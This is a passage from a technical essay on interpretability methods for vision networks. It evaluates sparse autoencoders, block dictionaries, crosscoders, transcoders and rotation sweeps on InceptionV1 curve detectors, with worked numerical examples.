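The close match between the first two columns is partly luck, since the idealized numbers are only illustrative, but it shows that a family of one-peak detectors is enough to produce harmonics of this size. The harmonics are real properties of the network's response, as the researchers conclude, but they aren't evidence that the network has separate mechanisms for the second and third harmonics. A better control would replace the real curve detectors with simulated ones that have a single peak of the same width, to test whether any harmonic is stronger in the real network.

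### Units that repeat after half a turn

Some families in InceptionV1 repeat after 180 degrees instead of 360. *Structuring Sparsity* explains this by proposing that their units read the second harmonic of the curve block. Fel, Kowal and Byun state this explanation as a finding in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a shorter presentation of the same work. Neither publication presents a separate test of it.

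Olah and colleagues explain the repetition more simply, by the symmetry of lines described earlier. Their examples are edge and line detectors, not curve detectors. A line looks the same after a half turn, so every unit must respond to it the same way, whichever harmonics the unit depends on.

A second harmonic in the block doesn't favor either explanation, because any family of curve detectors contains one. For example, the four later units in the earlier circuit respond only to curves at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, respectively. If we add the responses of the first and third and subtract those of the second and fourth, the result is 10, −10, 10, −10 as a curve turns in steps of 90 degrees. This combination repeats after 180 degrees, although none of the four units does.

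Testing the harmonic account would first require a unit that responds equally to a drawn curve and to the same curve after a half turn. A line won't do, for the reason above. One could then remove the second harmonic from the layer's activations and check whether the unit's two peaks disappear while ordinary curve detectors keep their main peak. Under the older account, the unit responds to the straight middle of the curve, so its response should grow as the curve is flattened into a line. Both accounts could be true of the same unit, since a detector of straight pieces responds to opposite curves and so contributes to the second harmonic. The echoes of the early curve detectors, which respond weakly to the opposite curve, would also contribute.

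### Choosing between units, features and blocks

The ten units, Gorton's SAE features and the curve block all fit the same sweep because, as the arithmetic at the start of the section shows, each divides up the same set of responses in a different way. *Structuring Sparsity* gives two other reasons for using blocks.

The first test used synthetic data whose true features were known. The researchers placed 128 features in a 128-dimensional space. Half were single directions, and half were curved shapes such as circles, spheres and tori. Each data point was the sum of four features. For every feature, the researchers found the best-matching block and measured how much of the feature's contribution it explained. The three versions of the BSF averaged an R² between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the 0.99 achievable when the true features are known. An SAE averaged about 0.53, even though the researchers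 let it use as many directions as each feature occupied.

This shows that BSFs recover such features if a network has them, but not that InceptionV1 has them, because the researchers generated the data from the same assumption that motivates the BSF.

The second argument uses description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a given accuracy. These bits encode which blocks are active, the numbers inside them, the remaining error, and a share of the dictionary. Using blocks greatly reduces the bits needed to specify which directions are active. Choosing 8 active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 81 bits. If each block has four directions, choosing the same 32 directions individually out of 16,384 takes about 330 bits.

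At the accuracy needed for classifying images, the BSF with perpendicular directions gave the shortest descriptions with two to four dimensions per block, and it beat one-dimensional blocks at every dictionary size tested. Without that constraint, the best block size was between one and three dimensions. The researchers note that the minima are shallow and trust the direction of the effect more than any exact value. The comparison keeps the number of blocks equal, so a dictionary with three-dimensional blocks has three times as many directions as the SAE it is compared with. The comparison is still reasonable because the score penalizes those extra directions. However, the advantage in reconstruction shrinks as dictionaries grow.

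Description length is a better way to choose between descriptions than the sweep, because it counts a description's length as well as its fit. But the researchers measured it on the vision transformer DINOv3, not on InceptionV1. The case for a single curve feature in InceptionV1 therefore rests on the synthetic data, an analogy with DINOv3, and the fact that training put the curves in one block. This evidence makes the idea plausible, but the network's later layers could still use the curve detectors one at a time. Fel and colleagues also doubt that blocks are the right assumption for every kind of network.

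Drawing two curves in the same patch and varying their angles independently might separate the accounts better. In the model behind the BSF, each active feature has one position at a time, so the curve feature has only one orientation, whereas separate curve features can be active together. If the response to both curves is roughly the sum of the responses to each, it will usually lie far from the path that single curves trace, and a single feature with one orientation will describe it poorly. If one curve suppresses the other, the single feature fits better. Curves at opposite orientations are a good starting point because their first harmonics cancel and only the even ones add up.

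### Group crosscoders

The SAEs and the BSF learned from ordinary images, and the rotations came afterward. Gorton's group crosscoder brings the rotations into training. It reads the activations h(x) for an original image x and predicts the activations for every transformed version gx:

z = ReLU(W h(x) + b), and then ĥ(gx) = V_g z + c_g.

Each of the 32 transformations g (16 rotations and their mirror images) has its own output weights V_g. After masking and realigning the grids as described earlier, training minimizes

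sum over g of ‖h(gx) − ĥ(gx)‖² + λ × sum over i of z_i ‖v_i‖.

Here v_i is the 32 output directions of feature i joined into one list, which has 15,360 entries for the 480 units of mixed3b. Each feature therefore predicts responses across a whole orbit. One slice of the list contains the predictions for which units should respond to the original image, the next contains those for the image after a turn of 22.5 degrees, and so on.

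Comparing the slices of one feature shows its symmetry. Suppose a curve feature involves four units and its slices at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees are

(10, 0, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0, 0), (0, 0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 10).

The cosine similarity between any two of these slices is 0, so the pattern repeats only after a full turn. A line feature involving two units might have the slices (10, 0), (0, 10), (10, 0) and (0, 10). The first and third are identical, so their similarity is 1 and the pattern repeats after 180 degrees. Gorton plotted these similarities for three features of decreasing curvature. The curve features matched only themselves, while the line feature showed a second band of high similarity half a turn away.

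This result is useful because nothing in the objective favors a period of 180 or 360 degrees. Each transformation has its own weights, which could have taken any values. The result also agrees with what the shapes imply. But the evidence covers only a few features, and a picture of similarities doesn't show how accurately the crosscoder predicts the activations for each rotation.

Gorton also used the slices to sort features into families. Turning a feature means moving each of its slices to the next place in the list. For every pair of features, Gorton took the highest cosine similarity over all 32 transformations, so two curve features that differ only in orientation count as nearly the same. In a map based on these similarities, the features formed clusters that largely match the families people had found by hand. One cluster ran gradually from rounded divots to sharp corners. A map of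 ordinary SAE features had less distinct clusters.

Part of that difference comes from the measure. For the SAE, Gorton compared features by plain cosine similarity, under which rotated copies of a feature look unrelated. The group crosscoder's measure takes the highest similarity over all transformations, so rotated copies count as similar. A fair comparison would record each SAE feature's responses to the 32 versions of many images and apply the same measure to them. Gorton mentions earlier work on this approach but gives no results, and notes that the lists of responses become very long.

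### Equivariant SAEs

A group crosscoder needs new output weights for every transformation. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid this by assuming that a transformation of the image has the same linear effect on every activation:

h(gx) ≈ M h(x),

where M is a matrix that doesn't depend on the image. If h(x) is a sum of feature directions d_i with strengths z_i, then

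h(gx) ≈ sum over i of z_i × M d_i.

Rotating the image changes each feature's direction but not its strength. For four evenly spaced curve detectors and a quarter turn, M moves each entry of the list to the next place. In general M can be any matrix, so the assumption is much weaker than the claim that rotation moves activity from each unit to a rotated copy of that unit. A good fit shows that the effect of a rotation is linear but gives no information about single units.

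Training has two independent parts. One fits M by minimizing

‖h(gᵖx) − Mᵖ h(x)‖²,

where p is the number of times the transformation is applied. For quarter turns, p runs from 1 to 4, so four applications of M should restore the original activations. If the transformations also include flips, a second matrix handles those. The other part trains an SAE whose output ignores the transformation. With E for the encoder and D for the decoder, Erdogan and Lucic tried three losses:

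- The canonical loss, ‖h(x) − D(E(h(gx)))‖², asks the SAE to rebuild the original activations from the transformed ones.
- The latent loss adds λ‖E(h(x)) − E(h(gx))‖² to the usual reconstruction error, which pushes the feature strengths to be equal.
- The output loss adds λ‖D(E(h(x))) − D(E(h(gx)))‖² instead, which pushes the rebuilt activations to be equal.

To test the linear assumption, they compared M's predictions with a baseline that predicts no change in the activations. The table gives the R² scores of both for quarter turns. The last column gives the share of the change that M explains, 1 − (1 − R² with M) / (1 − R² with no change), which is the baseline-relative score introduced earlier.

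| Network and images | R² with M | R² with no change | Share of the change explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, drawn shapes | 0.993 | 0.176 | 99% |
| Small fully connected network, drawn shapes | 0.998 | 0.668 | 99% |
| ImageNet vision transformer, drawn shapes | 0.981 | 0.950 | 62% |
| ConvNeXt network, galaxies | 0.942 | 0.908 | 37% |
| DinoBloom transformer, blood cells | 0.883 | 0.777 | 48% |

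The convolutional network's score is strong evidence for the linear assumption, because rotation changed its activations greatly and M predicted nearly all of the change. The vision transformer's score of 0.981 is almost as high but is much weaker evidence, because its activations hardly changed and predicting no change at all already scored 0.950. M missed more than a third of the small change that did occur. For galaxies and blood cells, it missed more than half. The linear assumption therefore holds best for the two small networks that Erdogan and Lucic trained on the drawn shapes, and less well for the three large pretrained ones.

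Erdogan and Lucic judged the SAEs mainly with probes, simple classifiers trained on each SAE's output to predict, for example, whether an image contains a certain shape. Probes trained on the Equivariant SAEs did better than those trained on ordinary SAEs in almost every comparison. When probes could use four features to detect a shape in a particular orientation, they scored about 0.76 with the Equivariant SAEs and 0.56 with an ordinary SAE of the same width, where 1 is perfect. The Equivariant SAEs usually rebuilt the activations of the three pretrained networks less accurately than ordinary SAEs did, but tended to be more accurate on the two small networks. Erdogan and Lucic conclude that reconstruction quality is a poor guide to whether features are useful.

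That conclusion seems right, but the orientation questions do not compare the two kinds of SAE fairly. The Equivariant SAE learns to remove orientation from its features, and M restores it by turning the reconstructed activations to the correct angle. Someone has to specify how many times to apply M, and that number reveals how far the image was turned. The galaxy and blood-cell tests avoid this problem because their labels do not depend on orientation and the probes used only the features. The Equivariant SAEs did better there too, although probes on the networks' own activations often did at least as well as probes on either kind of SAE.

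### When training builds in the symmetry

A rotation sweep on an Equivariant SAE would give flat tuning curves at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees because the loss function penalized the SAE for anything else. The flat curves would therefore not show that the network itself has rotation-invariant features. Even if InceptionV1 had no curve detector at 270 degrees, the SAE might learn to respond equally at all four angles by relying on other units that respond at 270 degrees.

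The group crosscoder has this property in a stronger form. It calculates feature strengths from the original image alone and uses them for all 32 versions, so its features are invariant by construction, as Erdogan and Lucic point out. Their constant strength is therefore not a finding, though the contents of the slices are.

| Dictionary | Transformed images in training | What training imposes | What a rotation sweep can still test |
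|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | none | few active features | where features peak and how wide the peaks are |
| BSF | none | few active blocks | whether one block covers all orientations |
| Group crosscoder | 16 rotations, with reflections | one strength for all versions of an image | which units respond at each angle, and when the pattern repeats |
| Equivariant SAE | quarter turns and flips | nearly equal strengths for all versions | how much of the change M predicts |

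An independent test of a dictionary trained on transformed images has to use something left out of training. New images are the minimum, but they only show that the dictionary learned more than its examples, so new angles are a better test. An Equivariant SAE could learn M from turns of 22.5 degrees alone, and M⁴ should then predict the effect of a quarter turn. Small errors grow with each multiplication, so an accurate prediction would be stronger evidence than a good fit at the trained angle. A group crosscoder can't extrapolate this way because it has separate weights for each angle, but one could leave every second angle out of training and check whether the responses measured there lie between those predicted for the neighboring angles.

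A harder test would use an entirely different transformation, such as hue rotation. Gorton suggests hue rotation as a group for future crosscoders, but leaving it out of training could be just as useful. A crosscoder trained only on spatial rotations predicts which units respond when an image with red on the left and gray on the right is turned 180 degrees. If InceptionV1's color-contrast units tie hue to orientation as described earlier, the same units should respond when the image stays in place and its red changes to cyan.

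## Surrogates that replace a computation

A transcoder or a hand-written network computes a layer's activations itself, unlike an SAE or a block dictionary. A researcher can therefore run the original and the surrogate on the same rotated or recolored images and compare their responses at every step.

### Running both on the same sweep

The surrogate and the original need to receive exactly the same pixels. The researcher also has to decide which unit of the surrogate corresponds to which unit of the original. This is easy for a transcoder's output, because it predicts the activations of the original's units, but the features inside the transcoder may have no counterparts. For a hand-written network, the theory behind it specifies which unit should prefer which orientation. If the surrogate is a separately trained network, the researcher has to search for the best match, and that search should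 use ordinary photographs instead of the sweep. Otherwise, a curve detector whose peak is 36 degrees off would be matched to the wrong neighbor, and the researcher would miss the error.

The comparison should cover the shape of the tuning curves, their size, and where they disagree. As an example, the table compares three imaginary surrogates with the idealized curve detector from earlier over a sweep of 20 angles. The detector gives 10 at its preferred angle, 7 at 18 degrees to either side, 2 at 36 degrees and zero elsewhere. The normalized error is the sum of the absolute differences between two curves, divided by the sum of all their responses. It is 14/42 for the surrogate at half height, 20/56 for the shifted one and 3/59 for the last.

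| Surrogate's tuning curve | Correlation | Normalized error | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as high at every angle | 1.00 | 0.33 | harmless if later weights compensate |
| Same shape, but peak off by 18 degrees | 0.77 | 0.36 | weights arranged for the wrong orientation |
| Same curve, plus a response of 3 to the opposite curve | 0.97 | 0.05 | missing inhibition |

The third surrogate has by far the lowest error and a nearly perfect correlation, but it lacks the negative weights that remove the echo, which are part of the mechanism. Plotting the difference at each angle would make this omission obvious.

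If the surrogate replaces several layers, the researcher must also choose whether to give each replacement the original network's activations, which tests the replacements one at a time, or let the surrogate run on its own earlier outputs, in which case errors can build up.

*DifFRACT* (2026) took the second approach with image generators. It replaced 32 multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), blocks that process each position separately, with transcoders at every step of generation, and compared the results on 512 prompts. It calls this a test of end-to-end faithfulness, but in the terms used here it measures response fidelity. The transcoders' normalized errors ranged from 0.04 to 0.23 for the part of the generator FLUX.1 dev that handles the image. The transcoders for another generator, SD3.5-medium, had lower errors, from 0.013 to 0.062, but used 867 to 2,986 active features per position instead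 of 137 to 584. The same sparsity penalty had less effect on SD3.5-medium because its activations are smaller. Raising a surrogate's fidelity may therefore reduce the simplicity that makes it useful.

### A network written by hand

*Curve Circuits* made this comparison with a surrogate built without training. The researchers worked out an algorithm from the weights of InceptionV1, then used its main ideas to write a new network from scratch. Olah, in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, calls this a clean-room reimplementation, a software term for rewriting a program without copying its code. The new network has hundreds of units in five layers, and a small Python program set its weights.

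The roughly 50,000 parameters follow a few rules. Gabor filters feed units that detect rough lines, which feed detectors of lines and small curves, which feed the larger curve detectors. At each stage, a unit has positive weights from earlier units aligned with the tangent of the shape it detects. A detector for the bottom of a bowl, for example, needs a horizontal line in the middle and lines that tilt upward at the sides. The units in each family are rotated copies of one another, so the programmer can design one and rotate its weights to get the others.

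On drawn curves, the artificial units' responses approximated those of the natural units across a range of orientations and radii. However, the artificial units were less robust to color and texture, probably because the shape units in InceptionV1 also take input from texture and color units, which the simple rules leave out. Varying the angle and radius of plain arcs would miss this difference, but varying the hue of filled shapes should reveal it.

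A match like this is better evidence for a mechanism than a match from a fitted network. Suppose the sweep records 2,000 responses, from ten units at 20 angles and ten radii. A network with 50,000 adjustable weights could probably fit all of them in many ways, most of them unlike the way InceptionV1 computes them. A program that follows a few rules has much less freedom. If the rules had left out inhibition between opposite curves, the artificial units might have shown an echo, and there would have been no training to remove it.

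This advantage shrinks if the authors revise the program after seeing the results. They had already studied the natural curve detectors' responses in detail, and each adjustment that brings the artificial curves closer to the natural ones makes the match less surprising. A stricter test would fix the program first and then use a sweep that the authors had not used to write it, such as the series that changes gradually from an angle to an arc. Even a perfect match would show only that the algorithm can produce these responses. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses it comes from the network's weights, where the authors found the rules.

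### A transcoder that memorizes

Olah's example of a transcoder with a mechanism that the original lacks starts from a very simple network, which computes the absolute value of each of its inputs with two ReLU units:

|x_i| = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i).

The training data consisted of lists of numbers that were either zero or random values between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on them recovered the two units for each input almost exactly. Olah then added one special input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), and repeated it so that it made up 5% of the data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that responds to p and outputs p:

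p × ReLU(λ p·x − b).

The original network treats p like any other input, so this feature is not part of its mechanism. The sparsity penalty encourages the memorized feature because it can handle p alone, while the ordinary solution needs three active features. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, and found that their product determined whether such features formed.

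Suppose λ = 1 and b = 2, and consider only the first three inputs. A sweep that moves one input from −1 to 1 while the other two stay at zero takes p·x − 2 from −3 to −1, so the memorized feature never responds. At p, the expression equals 3 − 2 = 1 and the feature correctly outputs (1, 1, 1), so neither test reveals an error in this feature.

An input such as (1, 1, 0.5) might expose the memorization. The memorized feature then has a strength of 0.5 and outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), whereas the correct output is (1, 1, 0.5). The ordinary features can also contribute to the total. They can't be fully active at p, because the output would be twice as large as it should be, and Olah found that they had rotated so that p no longer activated them. If (1, 1, 0.5) doesn't activate them either, the first two outputs will be half the correct size.

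This suppression can cause errors elsewhere. We can illustrate this with invented weights, rather than Olah's trained ones, by replacing ReLU(x₁) with ReLU(x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃), changing the features for x₂ and x₃ in the same way, and leaving the features for negative values unchanged.

| Input | Correct output | Surrogate's output |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
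| (1, 1, 0.5) | (1, 1, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.75, 0.5) |
| (−1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0.5, 0.5) |

If a researcher sweeps the first input and plots only the first output, the tuning curve is perfect. The problem appears only in the other two outputs, and only when the first input is negative, so it is worth recording every unit during a sweep, including those that should stay inactive.

In InceptionV1, clocks might lead to a similar shortcut, since their rims often appear with short markings. A transcoder could learn one feature for the combination instead of separate features for the curve and the markings. Plain arcs might not activate that feature at any angle. A better test would be to draw an arc with markings and then fade out the markings, like lowering the third input from 1 to 0.5.

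### Comparing slopes

The memorized feature can also be found at p, where the outputs match perfectly, by looking at the Jacobian. This is a table of slopes that gives the rate at which each output changes with each input. For the first three inputs at p, the Jacobians are

original: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)
memorized feature: (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1),

with one row for each output. If the first input falls by 0.1, the original's output changes by (−0.1, 0, 0), while the memorized feature's changes by (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1).

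Olah therefore suggests Jacobian matching, which adds a penalty to the transcoder's training:

‖J_original − J_transcoder‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between the two tables. In the example, six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6. The Jacobian depends on a layer's weights but ignores differences that have no effect on the computation, such as the order of the units or a rescaling that later weights cancel.

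Calculating the whole table for a large layer would take a lot of computation. Olah instead multiplies both Jacobians by a random list of numbers v and compares the results, which gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant. If each of the three entries of v is 1 or −1 at random, two of the eight possible lists give a squared difference of 12 and six give 4, for an average of 6. In the toy model, adding this penalty removed the memorized feature, but the features for the three affected inputs remained slightly rotated.

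A sweep tests the same slopes in fewer directions. At a given angle, the slope of a layer's tuning curves is the layer's Jacobian multiplied by the direction in which rotation changes the layer's input. Shifting the hue adds a second direction, and random lists eventually cover every direction.

Olah also describes a way for a transcoder to satisfy the penalty without learning the right mechanism. For example, at x = 1, the feature ReLU(10x − 9.9) with an output weight of 0.1 has a strength of only 0.1 and adds just 0.01 to the output, but it contributes a slope of 1. Many such features could correct the Jacobian at the training points while adding little to a sparsity penalty that sums feature strengths. A penalty closer to counting active features discourages this, and Olah suggests also penalizing each feature's contribution to the Jacobian.

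Superposition is another reason not to aim for a perfect match to the Jacobian. If a layer spreads one feature over ten units that also help represent other things, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large component for the active feature and nine small ones for the rest. A transcoder that reproduced all ten components would copy the interference as well as the mechanism. Olah presents Jacobian matching as a sign that progress is possible and treats all these results as preliminary.

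*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compared the Jacobians of six transcoders for Gemma 3 language models with those of the original layers. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower on cosine similarity than a simpler surrogate that kept a sparse selection of the original units. Almost all of the transcoders' agreement with the original layers came from features close to single units, and the other features alone had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in most layers. If this also holds for vision networks, a few of InceptionV1's own units might represent its mechanism better than a transcoder's new features.

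### Skipping a step

Olah notes that a transcoder has to match the network after every layer, which limits how far its mechanism can diverge from the network's. The absolute-value example shows that the mechanism can still differ within one layer. Some surrogates also weaken the constraint between layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) uses cross-layer transcoders, whose features each read from one layer but can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones.

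Cross-layer transcoders make explanations shorter. When a language model had to complete an analogy about Copenhagen, single-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. But the single-layer version also had Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if the original model also has this reinforcement, the cross-layer version is unfaithful to the model's mechanism.

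A small network that checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d makes the problem easier to see. Each input is 1 or −1. The first layer computes

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1),
g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1),

and the second computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

If a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, then e and g are both 1, so i = 1. If c and d are equal, only e is 1 and i = 0.

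A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 inputs, with enough pressure toward sparsity, reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly but used no features in the second layer. It had eight working features in the first layer, four of which recognized the four input combinations that make i equal to 1, so it had in effect learned a lookup table. Removing the original network's second-layer unit stops the network from computing the right answer, even though the surrogate suggests that only one step is needed. Separate transcoders for the two layers did use the second layer, and the second layer's transcoder relied only on e, f, g and h.

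The sparsity penalty helps explain the difference. Ameisen and colleagues use a version that depends on the combined length of all a feature's output weights. A feature that writes with length 1 to each of two layers has a combined length of √2, or about 1.41, while two separate features have a total length of 2. Letting an active feature write to another layer therefore adds less to the penalty than using a second feature would.

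Unusual inputs, such as numbers other than 1 and −1, may expose the shortcut. One could argue that a wrong mechanism matters only if it causes wrong predictions on such inputs. The opposing view is that two mechanisms can differ even if they agree on every input.

The small network supports the second view, at least within its normal range. Suppose the four lookup features are ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) and the three versions with the signs of a − b, c − d or both reversed. These weights are illustrative, not the trained ones. The sum of the features equals i whenever a, b, c and d are all in the range from −1 to 1, so no sweep within this range could distinguish the two mechanisms. For a = 1, b = −0.5, c = 1 and d = −1, the original gives 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5, and the first lookup feature gives 3.5 − 3 = 0.5. The mechanisms differ outside this range. For a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 0, the original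 gives 1 and the lookup table gives 0.

Changing an internal value distinguishes the original from the lookup table on ordinary inputs. When a, b, c and d are 1, −1, 1 and −1, setting e to zero changes the original's answer from 1 to 0. The lookup table's answer stays at 1 because the table never uses e.

Ameisen and colleagues made this kind of comparison in language models. For each prompt, they added the surrogate's errors back in, which guaranteed that its activations and outputs exactly matched the original's. The match was therefore not evidence of a shared mechanism. They then made the same internal change in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The effects differed most in size, possibly because the surrogate held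 fixed a step that normally rescales the activations.

Larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations more accurately, but they predicted the direction of these effects slightly less accurately and their size considerably less accurately. A larger surrogate can therefore have higher response fidelity but lower mechanistic faithfulness.

### A model of mouse visual cortex

A surrogate fitted only to responses can still make good predictions for new stimuli. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) built a neural network to predict the activity of individual cells in the mouse visual cortex. They trained its shared core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice watching natural videos. They then froze the core and fitted the remaining parts to new mice, again using only natural videos.

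To test orientation tuning, they showed moving noise patterns in 16 directions, 22.5 degrees apart, to three of the new mice and to their models. The test covered about 30,000 cells. Earlier models trained on natural videos had struggled with synthetic stimuli, so the new model could easily have failed. Each of its outputs represents one particular cell, so they didn't need to search for matching units.

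Wang and colleagues measured how strongly each cell was tuned with an orientation selectivity index:

OSI = |Σ r(θ) e^(2iθ)| / Σ r(θ),

where r(θ) is the average response to direction θ. A flat tuning curve scores 0, and a cell that responds to only one orientation scores 1. The curve 1 + cos 2θ, which falls smoothly to zero 90 degrees from its peak, scores 0.5.

The preferred orientations of cell and model differed by a median of 4 degrees for the 11% of cells that scored above 0.5 in the model, and by 7 degrees for the 43% that scored above 0.3. Random guesses would be off by a median of 45 degrees, since two orientations can differ by at most 90. The differences can be smaller than the 22.5-degree steps because Wang and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the responses. These results leave out the majority of cells, whose tuning was weaker and whose preferred orientation is harder to define.

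This is strong evidence that the model predicts responses accurately for a type of stimulus it never saw in training. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring tuning in such models instead of in animals, which would free up recording time. That use does not require the model to work as the cortex does. They also compared versions of the network with and without attention, a mechanism that combines information from different positions according to its relevance. With the full training data, both versions predicted responses to every type of test stimulus about equally well, although they compute them differently.

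## How much a matching sweep proves

A sweep that matches the prediction is good evidence for the explanation. It changes one property of the image, so any change in the response must come from that property. The researcher can work out the expected tuning curve from the weights before running the network. Testing ten units at 20 angles gives 200 responses, any of which could contradict the prediction. The images also don't need to be labeled by hand, because the program that draws each curve sets its angle.

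The usual alternative to a sweep is to look at the photographs that excite a unit and name what they share. Almost any set of photographs has something in common, so this method almost always produces an explanation, whether or not it is correct. A sweep can show that an explanation is wrong. For example, comparing responses before and after a half turn was enough to rule out the power spectrum as a general account of V4 cells. But this advantage is smaller than it looks.

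### How many chances to fail

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, check explanations on unlabeled inputs by counting disagreements with the network and putting a confidence limit on the error rate. If n independent predictions all come true, the error rate is, with 95% confidence, below

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

One explanation matched the network on all of about 80,000 test inputs, which puts the 95% upper limit on its mismatch rate at 0.004%. For a matching sweep of 20 angles, the limit is 14%.

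Even that limit is optimistic, because neighboring angles aren't independent. The first three harmonics of the idealized curve detector account for about 90% of its variance, and seven numbers (an average, three strengths and three positions) describe them fully. If 20 angles are worth roughly seven independent measurements, the limit rises to 35%. Measuring at 200 angles would reveal finer irregularities but would hardly change the limit, so testing different curves is more useful than testing more angles. The limit also applies only to the kind of image the researcher sampled, here plain drawn curves.

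Researchers often already know a unit's responses when they write down its mechanism, so the prediction doesn't always come first. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) followed a stricter practice in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. Before running the live tests, they registered 223 claims about which parts of language models carry an answer, along with how many interventions each claim would take to establish. They established 220 of the claims, and 89% took a number of interventions within the predicted range. The equivalent for a sweep would be to publish the stimuli, the expected curve and the size of error that counts as failure beforehand.

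### One direction per image

Changing only one property makes a sweep easy to interpret, but it also limits what the sweep can test. Let R_t x be image x turned by an angle t. The slope of a unit's tuning curve is then

d/dt f(R_t x) = J v,

where v lists how fast each pixel value changes as the image turns, and J is the Jacobian at that image. For a single unit, J is one row of slopes, one for each pixel value. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the sweep combines all their slopes into one number.

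Suppose there are three pixels and v = (1, −1, 0). If the original unit's slopes are (3, 1, 0), its tuning curve has a slope of 3 − 1 = 2. A surrogate with slopes of (2, 0, 9) also gives 2, although it is very sensitive to the third pixel, which the original ignores. More generally, *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) proves that one can extend a smooth function from a low-dimensional surface to the whole space while freely choosing its slopes perpendicular to the surface.

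A curve detector in mixed3b takes input from a window only about 91 pixels wide, which reduces the number of input values to roughly 25,000. Sweeping radius and hue as well as angle tests three directions instead of one.

The best reply is that trained networks are more constrained than arbitrary functions, because they reuse the same filters everywhere and seem to be sensitive to few directions. In a network trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 input values, *Neural Expansion* (2026) found that typically only 10 to 15 of the Jacobian's singular values were clearly above zero. Each singular value measures sensitivity to one of a set of perpendicular directions. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (Chung and Kim, 2026) estimated the Jacobian's effective rank, roughly the number of directions that matter, at 14 to 30 for 26 vision encoders. The paper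 used effective rank to compare encoders, so these figures are more reliable as a ranking than as exact counts. If only about 20 directions matter, matching one of them leaves about 19 untested instead of 150,527.

This reply only partly helps. The few directions to which the original is sensitive can change from image to image, and may not include the direction of rotation. The surrogate may also be sensitive to changes that don't affect the original.

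A single unit or class output is also sensitive to only one direction at any given image, its gradient, so the strength of a sweep's evidence depends on how much of the gradient lies within the directions it covers. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured something close to this for class outputs. They generated handwritten digits from ten adjustable properties, so at each image they knew the ten directions in which a digit could change and still look like a digit. For an ordinary classifier, the part of the gradient within those directions had 0.31 of the gradient's total length, compared with about 0.1 for a random vector. Squared lengths add across perpendicular directions, so sweeping all ten properties would have accounted for only about a tenth of the gradient's squared length. Training on images altered to fool the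 network raised the share of the length to 0.68, or slightly less than half of the squared length.

Good performance doesn't guarantee a better figure. Bordt and colleagues prove that a classifier can make no test errors while nearly half of its gradients point entirely away from the natural directions. Chung and Kim argue that common training objectives do little to constrain local sensitivity.

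These results concern whole networks, and a unit a few layers from the pixels can vary less. The objection also matters less for a hand-written network than for a transcoder, because the hand-written network's few rules leave little room for hidden sensitivities.

### An input that curves never excite

More directions would not solve every problem. Take the four-unit circuit, in which each later unit adds the early response at its own orientation and subtracts the opposite one. Now give the later 0-degree unit another input, from a unit that responds with 10 to fur and 0 to anything else:

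response = ReLU(early 0° − early 180° + 0.8 × fur).

If fur alone excites all the early curve units equally, their contributions cancel, and the responses are as follows.

| Image | Claimed circuit | Circuit with the fur input |
|---|---|---|
| Curve at 0° on a plain background | 10 | 10 |
| Curve at 90° on a plain background | 0 | 0 |
| Fur without a curve | 0 | 8 |
| Curve at 0° on fur | 10 | 18 |
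| Curve at 90° on fur | 0 | 8 |
| Curve at 180° on fur | 0 | 0 |

Every sweep with plain drawn curves passes, whether it varies angle, radius, color or fill. Comparing all 150,528 slopes on those drawings wouldn't distinguish the two circuits either. As long as the fur unit's sum stays below zero, its ReLU output has zero slope in every direction, so the two circuits have the same Jacobian at every drawing.

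Photographs can reveal the extra input. If fur fills one patch in 20, a random sample of 60 patches has a 95% chance of including some. For an input that matters in only one patch in 2,000, the same chance requires about 6,000 patches. The sample must include patches without curves, because a response of 8 to fur alone is the clearest sign of an extra input.

Inspecting the weights can be faster. A weight of 0.8 is easy to notice beside weights of 1 and −1. But if the network spreads the same influence over ten units with weights of 0.08, each weight may look like one of the many small ones in InceptionV1 whose role nobody understands.

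Good examples are enough to show that a unit responds to curves, but showing that it responds to nothing else requires ruling out every alternative. Audits by He and colleagues show how large this difference can be. They tested claims about attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. Showing that a small set of heads was enough to carry the answer took between 32 and 45,000 interventions. Ruling out each head individually took about 1,000, and ruling out every pair took 100,000 to 300,000.

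### Rival mechanisms

How much a match should raise confidence depends on how often a wrong mechanism would also produce it. In terms of odds,

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass if right) / P(pass if the rival is right).

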